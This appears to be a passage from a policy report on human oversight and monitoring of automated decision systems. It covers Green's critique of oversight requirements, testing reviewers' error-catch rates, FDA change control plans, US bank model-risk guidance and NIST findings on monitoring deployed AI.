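Even where the duties are clear, they help only if the people assigned to oversight can do the work. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents, and concluded that such requirements can do harm. By oversight he means a person's judgement about a particular output, which corresponds to human validation. His argument runs as follows:

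1. Governments treat a human overseer as the thing that makes a risky algorithm acceptable. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, Canada requires a person to make the final decision in high-risk cases, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition.
2. The overseer protects the public only if people can do what the policies expect of them.
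3. The vast majority of research suggests that people cannot do any of it reliably.
4. The requirement therefore gives a false sense of security, and agencies adopt flawed algorithms without dealing with the flaws.
5. When an algorithm causes harm, vendors and agencies can shift the blame to the staff who were supposed to catch it.

After the payroll switch, for example, the lender could blame the loan officer who had approved the wrong refusals.

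Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The experiments with planted errors support it. Allegheny, which uses one of the screening tools Green surveyed, is a partial counterexample because screeners there could check the original records. Another is Vaccaro and colleagues' result for tasks that people did better than the AI. The evidence fits a narrower premise, that people are unreliable overseers when they have no independent evidence or are worse at the task than the model.

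A defender of the policies could also reply that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. In the first lending example, the officer reduced the share of wrong decisions from 4% to 2.56%. But Green is worried about agencies that would not have adopted the algorithm without the promise of a reviewer. If the lender's staff would have been wrong in 2% of cases without the model, adopting it made decisions worse, even though the officer's review reduced errors. Nobody can observe the same agency without the requirement, so it is much harder to establish whether agencies would have rejected these tools.

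Review also serves purposes other than accuracy. A person can listen to an applicant's explanation and respond to circumstances that the model has no input for, and Green says policymakers are right to want to keep this kind of discretion. Discretion takes time, however, and *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases.

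### Testing the reviewers first

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If the evidence is insufficient, the agency should not use the algorithm in that decision. Green does not propose leaving decisions to the algorithm without human oversight.

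To collect such evidence, the lender could give its officers old files whose correct answers it knows, along with the model's recommendations. Measuring a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong recommendations. If the model is wrong 4% of the time, that means 2,500 files, or 625 hours at 15 minutes each. The lender could save time by using a higher share of wrong recommendations, but people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the officers would catch a larger share in the test than in their daily work. The 2,400 correct recommendations would be more than enough to tell whether officers overturn 1% of them or the 2.5% at which the benefit of review disappears.

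The EU has not settled on how to test compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but testing whether the operator would know when to press it requires an experiment.

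Even under Green's proposal, a test before launch measures only how well staff handle the errors the model makes at the time. The test set should therefore also include files in which the source itself is wrong. The agency would need to repeat the test after an upstream change, so it would have to know when one happens.

### Approval in advance for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law enacted in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can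 make those changes without applying again.

For a breast-screening program, the plan might describe how to reset the threshold for new scanner software. It could state how many images with known outcomes the company will collect, what share of cancers the program must still catch, and how the company will tell hospitals. At Grampian, the supplier had to work out much of this after the recall rate had risen. The plan covers only what the manufacturer does to its own product, so it would have saved time only after somebody had noticed the jump or reported the upgrade. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

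### Guidance that banks may ignore

US banking regulators concentrate on what happens after a model goes into use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance (OCC 2011). On 17 April 2026 these two and a third agency replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve 2026), which is less specific about upstream changes.

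| After launch | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Verify that internal and external data stay accurate, complete and consistent with the model's purpose | Evaluate the model in view of changes in "data relevance", among other things |
| Overrides by staff | Track them and analyse the reasons | No specific advice |
| Changes to code | Log all of them so that they can be audited | No specific advice |
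| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model and its importance warrant |
| Bought-in models | Validate them like the bank's own | Validate them, and monitor whether they stay accurate |

The old advice on external data describes the payroll problem almost exactly. The advice on overrides is valuable because it turns corrections of single cases into evidence about the model, which nobody did in Allegheny. If applicants bring payslips and the officer catches 60% of the new errors, her override rate rises from about 3.4% of cases to 9.3%. A colleague who tallied her overrides would need about 84 applications to detect the rise, by the formula used for recall rates. Without payslips, the rate would stay at about 3.3%, and the colleague would see no sign of the new errors.

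The 2026 text also has less force. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for disregarding it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It gives useful advice on products bought from vendors, which it defines to include data as well as models. Even if a vendor keeps its code and methods secret, the bank should check whether the model remains accurate and fit for its purpose.

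The guidance leaves out generative AI, such as the language model that reads payslips in the earlier example, and AI agents that act on their own. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of both. By June, examiners were already asking banks about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches", according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

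The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* summarises a framework for AI that the OCC gave its examiners on 4 November. The framework covers human approval of consequential decisions, records good enough to reconstruct what the AI did, and procedures for suspending it, but creates no new requirements for banks. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a vendor can switch the underlying model under a contract written before anyone considered the possibility. The firm recommends a clause requiring notice of material changes. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed triggers would help define "material"; banks would otherwise have to negotiate the definition with each vendor.

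An FDA plan commits a manufacturer to tests it agreed to before the sale, but the plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. The banking guidance covers changes in the data and the market, but it lets each bank decide how closely to monitor for them.

### What practitioners say they lack

Both the AI Act and the banking guidance assume that organisations can tell when a model's performance has changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports why this is often difficult. Written for the US standards agency, NIST, it draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report emphasises generative AI, and its workshop remarks are anonymous and come from notes. The remarks show what practitioners find hard, but not how common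 each difficulty is.

One missing item is a baseline, a record of how the system performed when it was working normally. Participants asked whether anyone had established one, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They were also unsure what should happen after someone detects an anomaly. The AI Act relies on the provider's instructions for much of this, but normal performance varies from place to place, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. A provider's instructions can therefore explain how a hospital should measure its own baseline, but they cannot give the correct value.

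Rao and colleagues also list missing outcome data as a barrier. A provider that must analyse performance under Article 72 may therefore have little data to analyse, particularly if its customers do not collect outcomes.

Participants also asked how information should pass "up and down the value chain", meaning between the companies that build, supply and use a system. Companies have reasons not to share information, since much of it is proprietary, disclosure can expose them to lawsuits, and they gain little from reporting incidents. Privacy law can prevent even a willing organisation from sharing activity logs without consent, because the logs may contain personal data.

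The Commission's template for monitoring plans, due three months before the first duties apply, could help with some of this. It could ask each provider to list the upstream systems its product depends on, the baseline each customer should record, and whom to tell when one of those systems changes. But providers write the plans, so the scanner manufacturer and the payroll company would still send notices only if a contract or another law required them to.
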